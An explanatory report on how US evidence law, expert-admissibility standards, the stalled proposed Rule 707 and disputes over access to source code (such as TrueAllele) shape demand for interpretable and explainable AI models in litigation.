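# How Litigation Risk and Jury Comprehension Shape Demand for Interpretable AI

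## What do courts need to know about an AI system, and what kinds of explanation exist?

Artificial intelligence now comes up in ordinary court disputes in the United States because banks, hospitals, employers and police forces use it to score applicants, read scans and search for faces. Many of these systems are machine learning models, which learn from large sets of past examples how much weight to give each piece of information, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Such a model can be accurate even though its developers cannot say why it gave a particular answer. That may not matter much if nobody complains, but in a lawsuit someone has to explain the model to an opponent who wants to discredit it, to a judge and perhaps to a jury.

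Interpretable AI refers to models and methods that let people follow how a system gets from its inputs to its output. The prospect of litigation is one of several reasons organisations want it. This pressure is strongest in the United States, where civil cases can go to a jury and each side can demand a great deal of the other's internal material. How much a court needs to know about a system depends first on the system's role in the case.

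### Evidence, cause of harm, contested decision

A prosecutor may offer a facial recognition match to place a defendant at the scene of a robbery. The system's output is then evidence, and the court needs to know how far to trust it. Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, the AI chapter of the federal judges' manual on scientific evidence, stress that such a tool predicts a match and does not confirm one the way a chemical test confirms a compound. They cite an 86 percent match rate for the FBI's tool when it compares an image with at least fifty potential matches from state licence databases, and add that this figure would not apply to another country's population. For such evidence, a court may learn most of what it needs from error rates and test conditions.

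In other cases the system allegedly caused an injury, as when a driverless car hits someone or a diagnostic program misses a tumour. The court has to reconstruct that one event and divide responsibility between the software and the people involved. Baker and Hobart suggest that a patient suing for malpractice might argue that the doctor relied too heavily on the program's negative result, or should have made more use of AI. Not every injury claim calls for an explanation, though. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), a report by a Harvard working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, gives the example of strict liability. Under this rule, a manufacturer pays for an injury caused by its badly designed product, even if the design decision seemed reasonable at the time.

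Finally, the system may have made, or helped to make, the decision that the plaintiff is contesting: a refused loan, a rejected job application, a longer sentence. In *The risks of the Workday AI lawsuit for banks*, Crosman (2026) notes that the current suit over Workday's hiring software, which scores of US banks use, raises the question of who is liable when an AI tool has unequal effects on different groups. Explanation matters most in disputes like this because the parties often disagree about the reason for the output. A good overall accuracy rate does not show whether the system rejected a particular person for a forbidden reason. As Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe, aggregate statistics can reveal that a system is biased but cannot assign blame for a particular decision.

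The same program can have two of these roles at once. In the malpractice suit, the diagnostic tool is an alleged cause of harm, and its printed result is probably also an exhibit.

### One rejected loan, from complaint to verdict

Suppose Dana Reyes applies for a $20,000 loan. The lender's model scores her application from her income, debts, rent payments and job history, and the lender turns her down. US law requires the lender to send her an adverse action notice stating the specific reasons for the refusal. Hers cites a short employment record. Reyes suspects that the rent and job data worked as a proxy for her race, meaning that they carried much the same information as race, which the lender may not use. Her suspicion is realistic, because the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as such proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts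 Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

A few months earlier, Reyes might have argued that the model rejected too many people of her race, whatever anyone intended. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that basis for a claim from the federal credit rule, effective 21 July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The change may not last, since two organisations sued to overturn it on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Without waiting for the outcome, Reyes claims that the lender knew the rent and job data stood in for race and used them for that reason, and that the notice gave a false reason for the refusal. Both claims depend on what happened between her application and the lender's answer.

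The first people who need to understand the model are her lawyers and, in practice, the data scientist they hire. They can learn about it during discovery, the pretrial stage when each side can compel the other to hand over documents, data and testimony. Dellefave (2026), a litigator writing for defence lawyers in drug and device cases, expects opponents of AI evidence to ask for the algorithm, the training data and some explanation of how the model works internally, and advises the side offering the evidence to decide early how it will respond. The lender's engineers have to understand their own system well enough to answer questions about it. At this stage, the judge needs to understand only enough to decide how much the lender must disclose.

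Months after refusing an application, a human loan officer can still give lawyers some explanation, but a model records its decisions only if its designers set it up to do so. If the lender has since retrained the model and discarded the old version, nobody can rerun Reyes's application. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that courts can deal with missing information in several ways, such as drawing an inference against the party that could have supplied it. A lender that expects to be sued therefore has a reason to store each decision and its inputs before it knows which decisions will end in court.

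The judge next rules on expert evidence. Reyes's data scientist wants to testify that the model relied on a proxy for race, and the lender's expert wants to testify that it relied on job history. The judge has to screen both, in most courts by asking whether the expert's method is reliable (the Daubert standard) and in some states by asking whether the relevant field generally accepts it (the Frye standard). So the judge must now understand the method as well as who owns which documents. Baker and Hobart raise another question for judges to settle, whether the people deciding the facts need to understand how the system works or only what it concluded. A good deal of money depends on the answer. The lender can present a validation study, a test of the model on cases with known answers, if results are enough, but someone must be able to explain the method if the jury has to follow it.

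At trial, the experts do that job, and so does the judge, through plain-language instructions. The jurors have to decide whether the reason on the notice was the real one and whether the lender meant to use race, a narrower question than how the model works. Nobody can compel them to say why they believed one expert over the other. Doshi-Velez and colleagues list the usual justifications for that rule, including the worry that jurors who had to explain themselves would favor popular but legally wrong results. Because jurors don't have to explain their verdicts, the lender learns little about which explanation persuaded them, and its lawyers are partly guessing about jurors when they advise on the next model.

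### Secrecy and complexity

Lawyers often call a system like the lender's a black box, or opaque model, but the term covers problems with different remedies. Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms*, distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the public's lack of technical training, and the way machine learning itself works at scale. An expert witness can make up for a lack of training, so the other two matter more in court.

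In *State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin, 2016), a defendant objected that the sentencing judge had consulted COMPAS, a commercial program that rates the risk of reoffending, because its secrecy kept him from assessing its accuracy. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, recounts in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the state's supreme court upheld the sentence, even though one of its justices complained that the court had repeatedly asked at oral argument how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. Baker and Hobart write that current recidivism algorithms are often proprietary but may be fairly simple. When a program is secret but simple, a judge can fix most of the problem with a protective order, which lets the opposing party inspect confidential material under restrictions.

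Complexity is a harder problem than secrecy. Baker and Hobart describe a Stanford algorithm that diagnosed tuberculosis from chest X-rays better than doctors did. Outside reviewers then discovered that it was also using the edge of the image to identify the type of X-ray machine, and that a portable machine raised the score for disease. The designers had not known this. If a court had ordered Stanford to hand over all the code and internal weights, it would have received a very long list of numbers that did not identify portable machines as a factor.

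A court order can therefore end the secrecy around a model without making the model less complex. Disclosure still helps because it lets an expert test the model, but the explanation has to come from those tests.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Reyes's lender could have avoided the difficulty by using a scorecard that added points for income and deducted points for each missed payment, and refusing anyone who scored below 600. A scorecard is an interpretable model, which means it is simple enough for a person to follow how its inputs produce its output. A bank employee could redo the calculation on paper in front of the jury.

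Suppose instead that the lender used a large neural network, a model that passes its inputs through many layers of weighted connections. The lender would then have to rely on a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. One common type, feature attribution, assigns each input a share of the contribution to the output, so that job history might get 40 percent and existing debts 25. Another type uses a simpler model that imitates the opaque one. Deeks cites researchers who made a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, that closely mirrored a black-box model of diabetes risk and let them see how it used factors such as cholesterol and nicotine dependence. A third type describes what would have changed the result, for example that Reyes would have got the loan with two more years in her job.

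Any of these might convince a jury, whether or not it is true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about models that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can be plausible without being at all faithful. For example, a developer can train a second program on explanations that humans wrote and have it generate a fluent rationale for every decision. The rationales will sound right because the program learned to imitate human explanations, but nothing ties them to the first model's workings. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They write that a convincing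 but false explanation may be the worst case.

People also cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model just by looking at it. Anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text, supposedly to show what mattered to the model. It actually highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever the model is wrong. Users would soon do better at their task because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, even though every highlight would be false. So a finding that an explanation helped people, or that jurors liked it, is no evidence that it is faithful.

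Jacovi and Goldberg are almost as wary of interpretable models, and say that a claim of built-in interpretability needs the same testing as any other. They also doubt that any explanation of a complex model is perfectly faithful, because explanations lose information by simplifying. The sensible question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose and for the type of case. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they treat persuasiveness as an incentive of the person explaining, not as a property of the explanation. This fits litigation rather well, because a lender pays for an explanation in order to win, even though its expert may be entirely honest.

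### What a legal explanation has to contain

Judges need to know only some things about a model, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues tried to identify them. They surveyed how US law treats human decision-makers and concluded that a legal explanation should let an observer determine how much a particular input influenced the result. In their view, the explanation need not trace every calculation, just as explaining a person's choice does not require tracing signals through neurons. They reduced the requirement to two technical properties.

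A local explanation covers a single decision, not the system in general. A lender may refuse one applicant because of her payment history and another because his income is too low. Neither could learn the reason for the refusal from a general description of how the lender weighs applications.

Counterfactual faithfulness means that the explanation is causal. If a lender tells an applicant that it denied her loan because of her income, and her income then rises, she can reasonably expect approval. This has to hold only for similar cases, so an explanation of how a program handled a frail elderly patient need not apply to a young patient with cancer.

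An expert can measure both. Here *x* is the details of Reyes's application and *ŷ* is the model's decision on it. The explanation is a simple rule, such as "refuse anyone with less than two years in the job", which gives its own decision, *ỹ*. The rule is locally faithful if *ỹ* and *ŷ* agree on *x* and still agree when *x* changes slightly. Reyes's expert might run 200 slightly altered copies of her application through the model. If the rule matches the model on 190 of them, it is 95 percent accurate for applications close to hers, and the other ten show where it fails. The expert doesn't need to look inside the model, which is why Doshi-Velez and colleagues think that companies can explain decisions without giving up trade secrets.

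Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose testing for race discrimination by changing only the applicant's race and seeing whether the answer changes. That test can't be applied directly to Reyes's claim, because the lender's model has no field for race. Changing its fields for rent and job history would show that they matter, but not whether they stand in for race. The researchers acknowledge that models can easily reconstruct sensitive traits from other data, and that no one can look for a proxy for a trait that nobody recorded. They want lenders to collect data on sensitive traits for testing only. They also admit that litigation is difficult for their approach, because the parties usually learn which factors matter only after the dispute has begun.

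Doshi-Velez and colleagues assumed in 2017 that developers train AI systems so that tiny changes in the input do not change the output chaotically. In 2020, however, Jacovi and Goldberg described modern language models as having highly irregular boundaries between one answer and another, which leads to odd behavior. If that is true of the lender's network, a rule that holds for 190 nearby applications could still fail on one that a juror would consider just as similar. The test is still worth running, but its result applies only to the applications the expert tried.

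### Deeks's prediction

Deeks argued that judges would decide case by case how much explanation is enough, and that their rulings would add up to a "common law of xAI" (explainable AI). She reasoned that Congress would have to legislate in general terms for a technology that keeps changing, whereas a judge can ask for what a particular dispute requires. A defendant facing a long sentence may want to know what would have lowered his score, while a court reviewing a government agency's rule may care more about how the whole model performed. Developers would then build the kinds of explanation that courts had asked for, and agencies, expecting litigation, would insist on them in advance.

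Deeks acknowledged that courts dealing with criminal justice algorithms had not yet begun to insist on explanations, which was puzzling given her own account. She attributed this to some mix of the idea's novelty, trade secret claims, the recency of public criticism and judges' lack of confidence with the technology. Six years later, Baker and Hobart still found that few cases or jury instructions addressed AI. Case law may not accumulate in the usual way, they suggest, because each AI application has its own algorithm, data and purpose, and many change while in use. A ruling on one system may therefore be of little help in judging another, or even the same system a year later. If they are right, developers will learn less from precedent about which models are acceptable than about which questions a judge is likely to ask.

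## Can a court admit the output of a model that nobody can explain?

A US court can usually admit the output if the side offering it has good test results and an expert to present them. Evidence law requires a reliable method, and a party can show that a method is reliable without explaining how it reached each answer. Admission is harder when the judge has to decide whether good overall results support the specific output in the case, or when no expert testifies.

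### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

The Frye standard comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), a murder case in which a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to let the defendant use a test that supposedly detected lies from changes in blood pressure. The court held that a scientific technique must be generally accepted in its field before it can be used as evidence, and psychologists and physiologists had not yet accepted this one. A judge applying Frye mainly has to find out whether specialists accept the technique. New York and Washington State are among the states that still use this standard.

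The Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in the federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The Court told judges to examine the method themselves and suggested five factors, none of them compulsory: whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and its general acceptance.

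Rule 702 sets four requirements for expert testimony. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, the methods must be reliable, and the expert must have applied them reliably to the facts of the case. Since 2023 the rule has also stated that the party offering the expert must persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets all four. Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the rule was changed because many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight, which meant leaving them to the jury.

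Under the amendment, a judge who doubts that an opaque model is reliable should exclude the testimony rather than admit it and tell the opponent to raise the problem in cross-examination.

### An opaque face-matching program, factor by factor

Suppose a prosecutor's expert wants to rely on a neural network that compares two photographs and classifies them as showing the same person or different people. Its developer cannot say which features of a face it uses. But the developer has tested it on 10,000 pairs of photographs of different people, and it wrongly matched 20 of them, a false-match rate of 0.2 percent.

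| What the judge considers | What the prosecutor can offer | Does it take an explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Results on pairs with known answers | No |
| Peer review | A published study that outsiders can repeat | No, but outsiders need access to the program |
| Error rate | 20 false matches in 10,000 pairs | No |
| Operating standards | Written rules on image quality, match threshold and program version | No |
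| General acceptance | Proof that specialists trust the program | Only if specialists insist on one |
| Reliable application to this case (Rule 702) | Tests on images like the one in evidence | Often, in practice |

Most of the Daubert factors, then, require a test of the program, not an explanation of how it works. The error rate still needs careful interpretation. Even at a false match rate of 0.2 percent per comparison, police who run one photograph against a database of 100,000 strangers should expect about 200 false matches. A small test can also make a program look more accurate than it is. If the program makes no false matches in *n* trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95 percent confidence level, so a perfect score on 300 pairs is compatible with an error rate of 1 percent. Someone in the courtroom has to know some statistics to raise these points,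 but nobody needs to look inside the network.

The last row of the table is harder, because an error rate is an average and the trial concerns one photograph. A program can also score well for the wrong reason, as the tuberculosis program did by detecting the type of X-ray machine. The law professors Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito (2024) describe a program that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, so its error rate would have been no guide to its accuracy on a husky photographed on grass. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) excerpted their article for its May meeting.

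The prosecutor has the same problem. The shop-camera image may differ from the test images in some way that affects the network's output, and nobody knows which differences do. The developer can deal with this by repeating the test in poor light, at low resolution, with older faces and so on, but each condition costs money and the developer has to think of it first. A faithful explanation would show which conditions to test, so a party that can explain less has to test more.

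Jurs and DeVito think testing is not enough. They argue that Daubert requires a judge to assess the method as well as the result, so admitting a neural network's match means accepting a conclusion without confirming its scientific basis. They would require the method to be transparent. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney (2025), whose article the committee also excerpted, argue that good independent testing can make up for the missing explanation, since testing and error rates are Daubert factors.

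Feigenson and Carney's reading of the list is more natural, since the list does not mention explanation. But a later Supreme Court case, *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), lets a judge exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion, and a judge who cannot see how a network reached its conclusion from the data may well find such a gap. The disagreement may also matter less in practice than it seems. Feigenson and Carney concede that nobody appears to have tested generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images, in a way that would satisfy Daubert, so for now their approach would exclude many of the same systems.

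### DNA software admitted, enhanced video excluded

In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), police in Michigan found a pistol in a chest in the house of Daniel Gissantaner, whose criminal record barred him from having one. The gun carried a mixture of DNA from three people, and only about 7 percent of it came from the contributor that prosecutors said was Gissantaner. A human analyst struggles with a mixture like that. The state laboratory used STRmix, a program that tries out many combinations of genetic profiles and weighs how well each accounts for the measurements. It reports a likelihood ratio:

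*LR* = P(DNA result if the suspect contributed) / P(DNA result if a stranger contributed instead)

The ratio for Gissantaner was 49 million, meaning that the DNA result was 49 million times more probable if he had contributed than if a stranger had. It does not mean that the odds of his guilt were 49 million to one.

The trial judge excluded the evidence, and the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed. Applying the Daubert factors, it found that scientists could test STRmix and had done so, that more than fifty peer-reviewed articles had discussed it, and that dozens of laboratories used it, including the FBI's. On error rates, the court cited a study of 300,000 people whose DNA was known not to be in a mixture. STRmix correctly excluded 99.1 percent of them, and most of its errors involved low ratios, far below 49 million.

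The court in *State v. Puloka* (2024) ruled the other way. Joshua Puloka, charged with killing three people outside a bar near Seattle, claimed self-defence. His lawyers offered a bystander's phone video that a videographer had sharpened with commercial AI software. The videographer did not know what videos the developer had used to train the software, and agreed that its algorithms were opaque and proprietary. A forensic video analyst for the prosecution testified that the enhanced version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original, so most of what a juror would see had not come from the camera.

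Washington uses the Frye test, so the judge had to decide which field's acceptance of the method counted. Video producers liked this sort of software, but the judge held that the relevant field was forensic video analysis, where nobody had reviewed the method or could reproduce it. The judge excluded the video and added that admitting it could lead to a time-consuming trial within a trial about how the model worked.

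Testing partly explains these rulings. STRmix had a long record of it, and the video software had no relevant record. But STRmix is also a statistical model whose developers had published their equations, so an expert can describe each step even if a juror could not follow the arithmetic. The video software had neither an explanation nor a validation study, and the lack of either might have been enough to exclude it. Neither court had to rule on the hardest case, a network that nobody can explain but that has excellent test results.

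### Does the choice of standard matter?

Both cases might well have ended the same way under the other standard. STRmix had wide acceptance, and the video software would have been hard to defend on testing, error rate and peer review. Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon looked for a difference between the standards in a much larger set of cases in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?* (2005). A defendant in state court can sometimes move the case to federal court, where Daubert applies. They reasoned that if Daubert were tougher on plaintiffs' experts, defendants in Frye states would have an extra reason to move their cases, and would lose that reason once their state adopted Daubert.

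Cheng and Yoon compared Connecticut, which switched to Daubert in 1997, with New York, which kept Frye, and then extended the study nationally. They found no evidence that the choice of standard made a difference. They suggested that Daubert had made judges more careful about scientific evidence whichever standard they formally applied. The study covers injury suits from before modern machine learning, and it measures defence lawyers' expectations rather than judges' decisions. But an organisation acts on expectations when it chooses a model, and these lawyers apparently did not expect a change of standard to matter much.

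What judges understand may matter more. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges for *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001). Nearly all supported the judge's role in screening expert evidence. Asked to explain the Daubert factors, 82 percent showed a clear understanding of general acceptance and 71 percent of peer review, but only 5 percent understood falsifiability, the idea behind testing, and 4 percent error rate. This is a problem for opaque models because the case for admitting them depends most on error rate. The survey is 25 years old, and judges have better guidance now. Still, a judge who is unsure what a false-match rate means may fall back on what other experts accept, or prefer a witness who can give a clear account of how the program works.

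### Experts who cannot explain their tools

Under Rule 702, the expert's understanding of the tool matters as well as the tool's record. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), a damages expert used two commercial tools to value eight patents. The Delaware federal court found the first tool unreliable because the expert could not explain how it calculated a patent's importance, according to a summary by the lawyers Barrington Dyer, Jacob Karim and Curtis Park that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules circulated.

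The expert did understand the second tool, which its vendor advertised as AI-powered, but his use of it failed too. He had weighted all its inputs equally without any reason to think that they tracked a patent's value. One input was the number of inventors named on the patent, which the court called a "dubious" indicator. An explanation can also give the opponent something to attack. If the expert had offered a well-validated score but been unable to list its inputs, nobody could have criticized the use of the number of inventors.

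Courts are more lenient when the expert's opinion does not depend on the tool. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), an engineer had used ChatGPT to confirm his view that a splitting maul was badly designed. The New York federal court let him testify because he had already reached that view from decades of experience and his own analysis. A New York state court was stricter in *Matter of Weber* (2024) with an expert who had checked his figures with a chatbot and could not recall what he had asked it.

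### What if there is no expert?

Rule 702 covers witnesses who give expert opinions. Suppose a police officer testifies, "I put the photograph into the program and it named the defendant." The officer is reporting what appeared on a screen, not giving an expert opinion. Furman writes that Rule 702 does not clearly apply to a witness who merely "pressed the button", even though the program is doing an expert's work.

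The main obstacle is then authentication, the requirement to show that an item is what the party says it is. The bar is low because the judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably find that the process gives accurate results, not whether it more likely than not does. Daniel Capra, a law professor and the reporter for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, collected examples for the committee. In one, a court admitted location evidence from an Apple AirTag through a witness who could not explain how the device worked.

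In another case, *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a New York federal judge excluded spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted. The defendant's experts believed that AI had helped create the spreadsheets, and the government said it had no technical knowledge of how the police had captured or decrypted the data. The outcome looks good, but Capra thinks it is risky to rely on authentication rules that are not really about reliability.

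The committee responded with proposed Rule 707. The version released for comment in August 2025 had two sentences. The first required machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the four requirements of Rule 702, if those requirements would apply to the same conclusion from a human witness. The second exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as a mercury thermometer or an electronic scale.

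### Who objected to Rule 707, and why

The committee held two public hearings in January 2026 and received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The opponents included lawyers who normally face each other in court.

Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers who mostly sue on behalf of injured people, argued that the rule was too broad. One plaintiffs' lawyer worried that it would cover fetal heart monitors and dashcam videos, which courts now admit routinely. Another argued that the cost of qualifying AI evidence would infringe the constitutional right to a civil jury. Capra answered that the rule would reach only output that amounts to an expert opinion, which dashcam video does not. The objection about cost is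 harder to dismiss, because a plaintiff with a modest claim may not be able to pay an expert to defend a program, while a large company usually can.

Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), which speaks for corporate defendants and their lawyers, thought the rule was too permissive. It wanted a presumption that machine-generated opinions are admissible only through an expert, and standards written specifically for machines instead of a reference to Rule 702. Capra objected to separate standards because courts would then apply different tests to the same program depending on whether an expert relied on it.

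The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) strongly favoured a rule but also wanted to require an expert. It wrote that prosecutors often introduce the output of investigative tools through police officers who know only how to operate them. Documents are a poor substitute for an expert because nobody can cross-examine them, and they often come from the company that sells the tool to the police. This is an argument against relying on a validation study alone, since its author is not in court to answer questions about its quality.

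Commenters also disagreed about whether there was a problem to solve. The Justice Department wrote that the rule was "likely to create problems where few problems currently exist", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. At the committee's May meeting, the department's representative called AI evidence without an expert an anticipated problem that had not yet appeared in court. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing it. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since prosecutors offer much of this evidence and defenders have to challenge it.

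Owens and Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who helped develop the rule, illustrated the gap with Cellebrite, a tool that police use to extract data from phones. A plain copy of a phone's contents may not need an expert. But if the software also infers who the owner's key contacts are, it is doing an analyst's job. Roth pointed out that a judge could currently admit that inference through a lay witness without any Rule 702 scrutiny, which she called untenable.

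Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School would close the same gap with the hearsay rule, according to the abstract of his article reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). Under that rule, witnesses generally cannot repeat in court what another person told them, unless an exception applies. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that an officer could not simply report that ChatGPT had named the defendant. He does not want to ban all such statements, and he thinks the hearsay framework is good at identifying the ones courts should admit.

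Furman explains the committee's doubt about this approach. The usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program. But hearsay law has always dealt with speakers whose minds nobody can inspect, and its exceptions depend largely on the circumstances in which someone made a statement. Bellin's approach would probably create less demand for interpretable models than Rule 707, because a court could apply it without asking how a model works.

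### The May 2026 redraft

The committee considered three new versions in May. One required an expert to establish that the AI was reliable, and another required an expert at trial as well. Members preferred a compromise, under which the party offering the evidence must ordinarily provide an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence", though the judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Roth took "provide" to mean that the expert might not have to testify in person, since experts already submit affidavits at admissibility hearings.

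The redraft also dropped the exemption for simple instruments, added a duty to give notice and replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence". It defined the new term, roughly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. This definition covers a computerised scorecard as well as a neural network, so an interpretable model would get no exemption, and its only advantage would be that the expert could explain it more easily.

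In the accompanying note, which guides judges in reading the rule, the committee says that if nobody can explain the process, the court "should in most cases" find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party may overcome this problem by showing, through an expert, how the developer trained the system and by establishing a low error rate, for example with validation studies.

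The words "through an expert" were new. An earlier version of the note, which included changes from November 2025, let a party overcome the problem with the same evidence but did not specify who had to present it. The addition addresses part of the ACLU's complaint, because an expert would now have to vouch for the studies. Thomas Allman, a former corporate general counsel, had favoured a presumption against black-box evidence, and the note comes close to one, though a well-funded developer can rebut it.

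James Beck, a lawyer who commented on the earlier draft, doubted that anyone could validate AI output without an expert. He cited questions in the federal judges' manual, including how a system weighs its data and what biases it has. Capra replied that, under the manual, courts can also verify AI output by "technical means", but he conceded that validation without an expert would be very unlikely for now.

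The note lists five things for a judge to consider:

- whether the training data represent the relevant population
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records it keeps, and whether someone can reproduce the output
- whether independent evaluators have tested it and have access to it
- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why it works

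An opaque model can do well on the first four with enough money and cooperation from its developer, and only the fifth requires anything like an explanation.

The committee did not define "explanation." Jurs and DeVito would require an explanation to reasonably represent what the system did, make sense to the person receiving it, and be detailed enough to justify the output. Their first requirement is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness. The draft contains nothing this specific, so a developer could produce a neat feature attribution chart and argue that it explains the process, even if nobody has checked the chart against the model. A judge who accepted this argument would let the developer skip the validation study, which is better evidence than the chart.

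Jeffrey Fazio, who is developing a legal AI platform, argued in a comment that the rule would reward companies that invest in verification. Fazio stands to gain from that, but the argument is plausible. If it is right, the rule would probably increase demand for tested models more than for interpretable ones.

### What happened to the rule

The committee did not recommend the redraft for a new round of public comment. Its members agreed unanimously in May to discuss it further with technical experts and practising lawyers in the autumn. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years.

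Evidence rules advisors were scheduled to meet in Boston on 15 October, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. Before the meeting, LCJ published *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, which treated the need for any rule as still open. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that no new rule had emerged by early November and that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. The article cites worries about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

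If the project ends there, an expert who relies on an opaque model will still have to satisfy Rule 702, while a party that offers the same output through the person who ran the model may only have to authenticate it. Bellin notes that the states have not agreed on a solution either. An opponent challenging the output will need test results or access to the model, which often only the developer has.

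## How much of a model can the opposing side inspect?

The opposing side can usually obtain documents about a model, but whether it can also see the code depends on the legal claim, the state and how well its lawyers justify the request. TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples, has been central to these disputes for more than ten years, and appeals courts in New Jersey and New York disagreed on whether a murder defendant could have its code examined.

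### Requests, trade secrets and protective orders

In a civil case, a party sends the other side a written list of the documents it wants and the questions it wants answered. If the other side refuses, the party can ask the judge to compel a response. Under the federal rules, the material must be relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, given factors such as the money at stake and the burden of producing it. The party asking has to show relevance first.

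Criminal defendants have extra difficulty getting a program's source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write. Prosecutors must disclose certain material that they hold, but they often buy an analysis from a private company and never possess the code. The defence then has to subpoena the company or persuade the judge to make the prosecution get the code.

A thorough request covers much more than code. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, describes a request by one defendant's lawyers for the code of the exact version used in his case, the outside software it relied on, design documents, bug reports, and the raw data from validation studies, including crashes and unexpected results. An expert needs the design documents to learn what the developers meant the program to do, since the code shows only what it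 does. The raw data could reveal failures that a published error rate leaves out.

Some of the material the opposing side wants to inspect may not exist. TrueAllele's founder, Mark Perlin, testified in the New York case that his team had "made no effort to preserve" earlier versions of the program. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues point out in *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) that developers do most of the documenting themselves, so they choose which features and consequences to record.

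The company usually answers that its code is a trade secret, meaning business information that gives it an advantage over competitors as long as it stays secret. Perlin said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software. New Jersey law lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it, unless the refusal would conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. Once the owner shows that the information qualifies, a defendant must show a sufficient need for it.

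Judges often settle disputes over access with a protective order, whose terms can make that access useful or nearly worthless. Perlin's company, Cybergenetics, offered to let Corey Pickett's expert see the code, but the two sides could not agree on conditions.

| | Cybergenetics's first offer | Pickett's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A time and place of the company's choosing, with a supervisor and video recording | A stand-alone computer that the company provides |
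| Notes | Handwritten only, and the company keeps them | Notes, screenshots and excerpts for the expert's report |
| Tools | No internet, phone or storage device | Any software the review requires |
| Penalty for a breach | An automatic $1,000,000 | Civil and criminal sanctions for wilful breaches |

The company later agreed to let the expert keep his notes but would not drop the automatic penalty. The state also wanted the defence to carry $3 million in liability insurance. Pickett's expert, the systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, objected that under these terms he could not run the code or email specialists in other fields. By contrast, the federal court in Northern California handles some of the country's most valuable patent cases, and its model order allows experts to print portions of code and sets no automatic financial penalty.

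Perlin also argued that reading the code would be pointless. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines, and he estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years. The judges concluded from the same estimate that an expert who may only read the code and take notes by hand does not have meaningful access to it.

### What TrueAllele computes

A person normally has two genetic variants, one from each parent, at each location a DNA test examines. Three variants at one location therefore suggest at least two contributors, but an analyst cannot tell from the variants alone who contributed which. Very small samples are harder to interpret because copying the DNA in the laboratory can make a real variant disappear or create a false signal beside a real one.

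An analyst sets how many contributors TrueAllele assumes and how long it runs. Like STRmix, the program in *Gissantaner*, TrueAllele then tries many combinations of genetic profiles and reports a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the DNA result is if the suspect contributed than if a stranger did.

These ratios can be enormous. In *People v Wakefield* (2022), decided by the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, the police laboratory's statistic for DNA on a murder victim's shirt collar was 1 in 1,088. TrueAllele's likelihood ratio for the same collar was 170 quintillion. The two numbers measure slightly different things, but much of the evidence's apparent strength came from the program, which used faint signals that the laboratory ignored.

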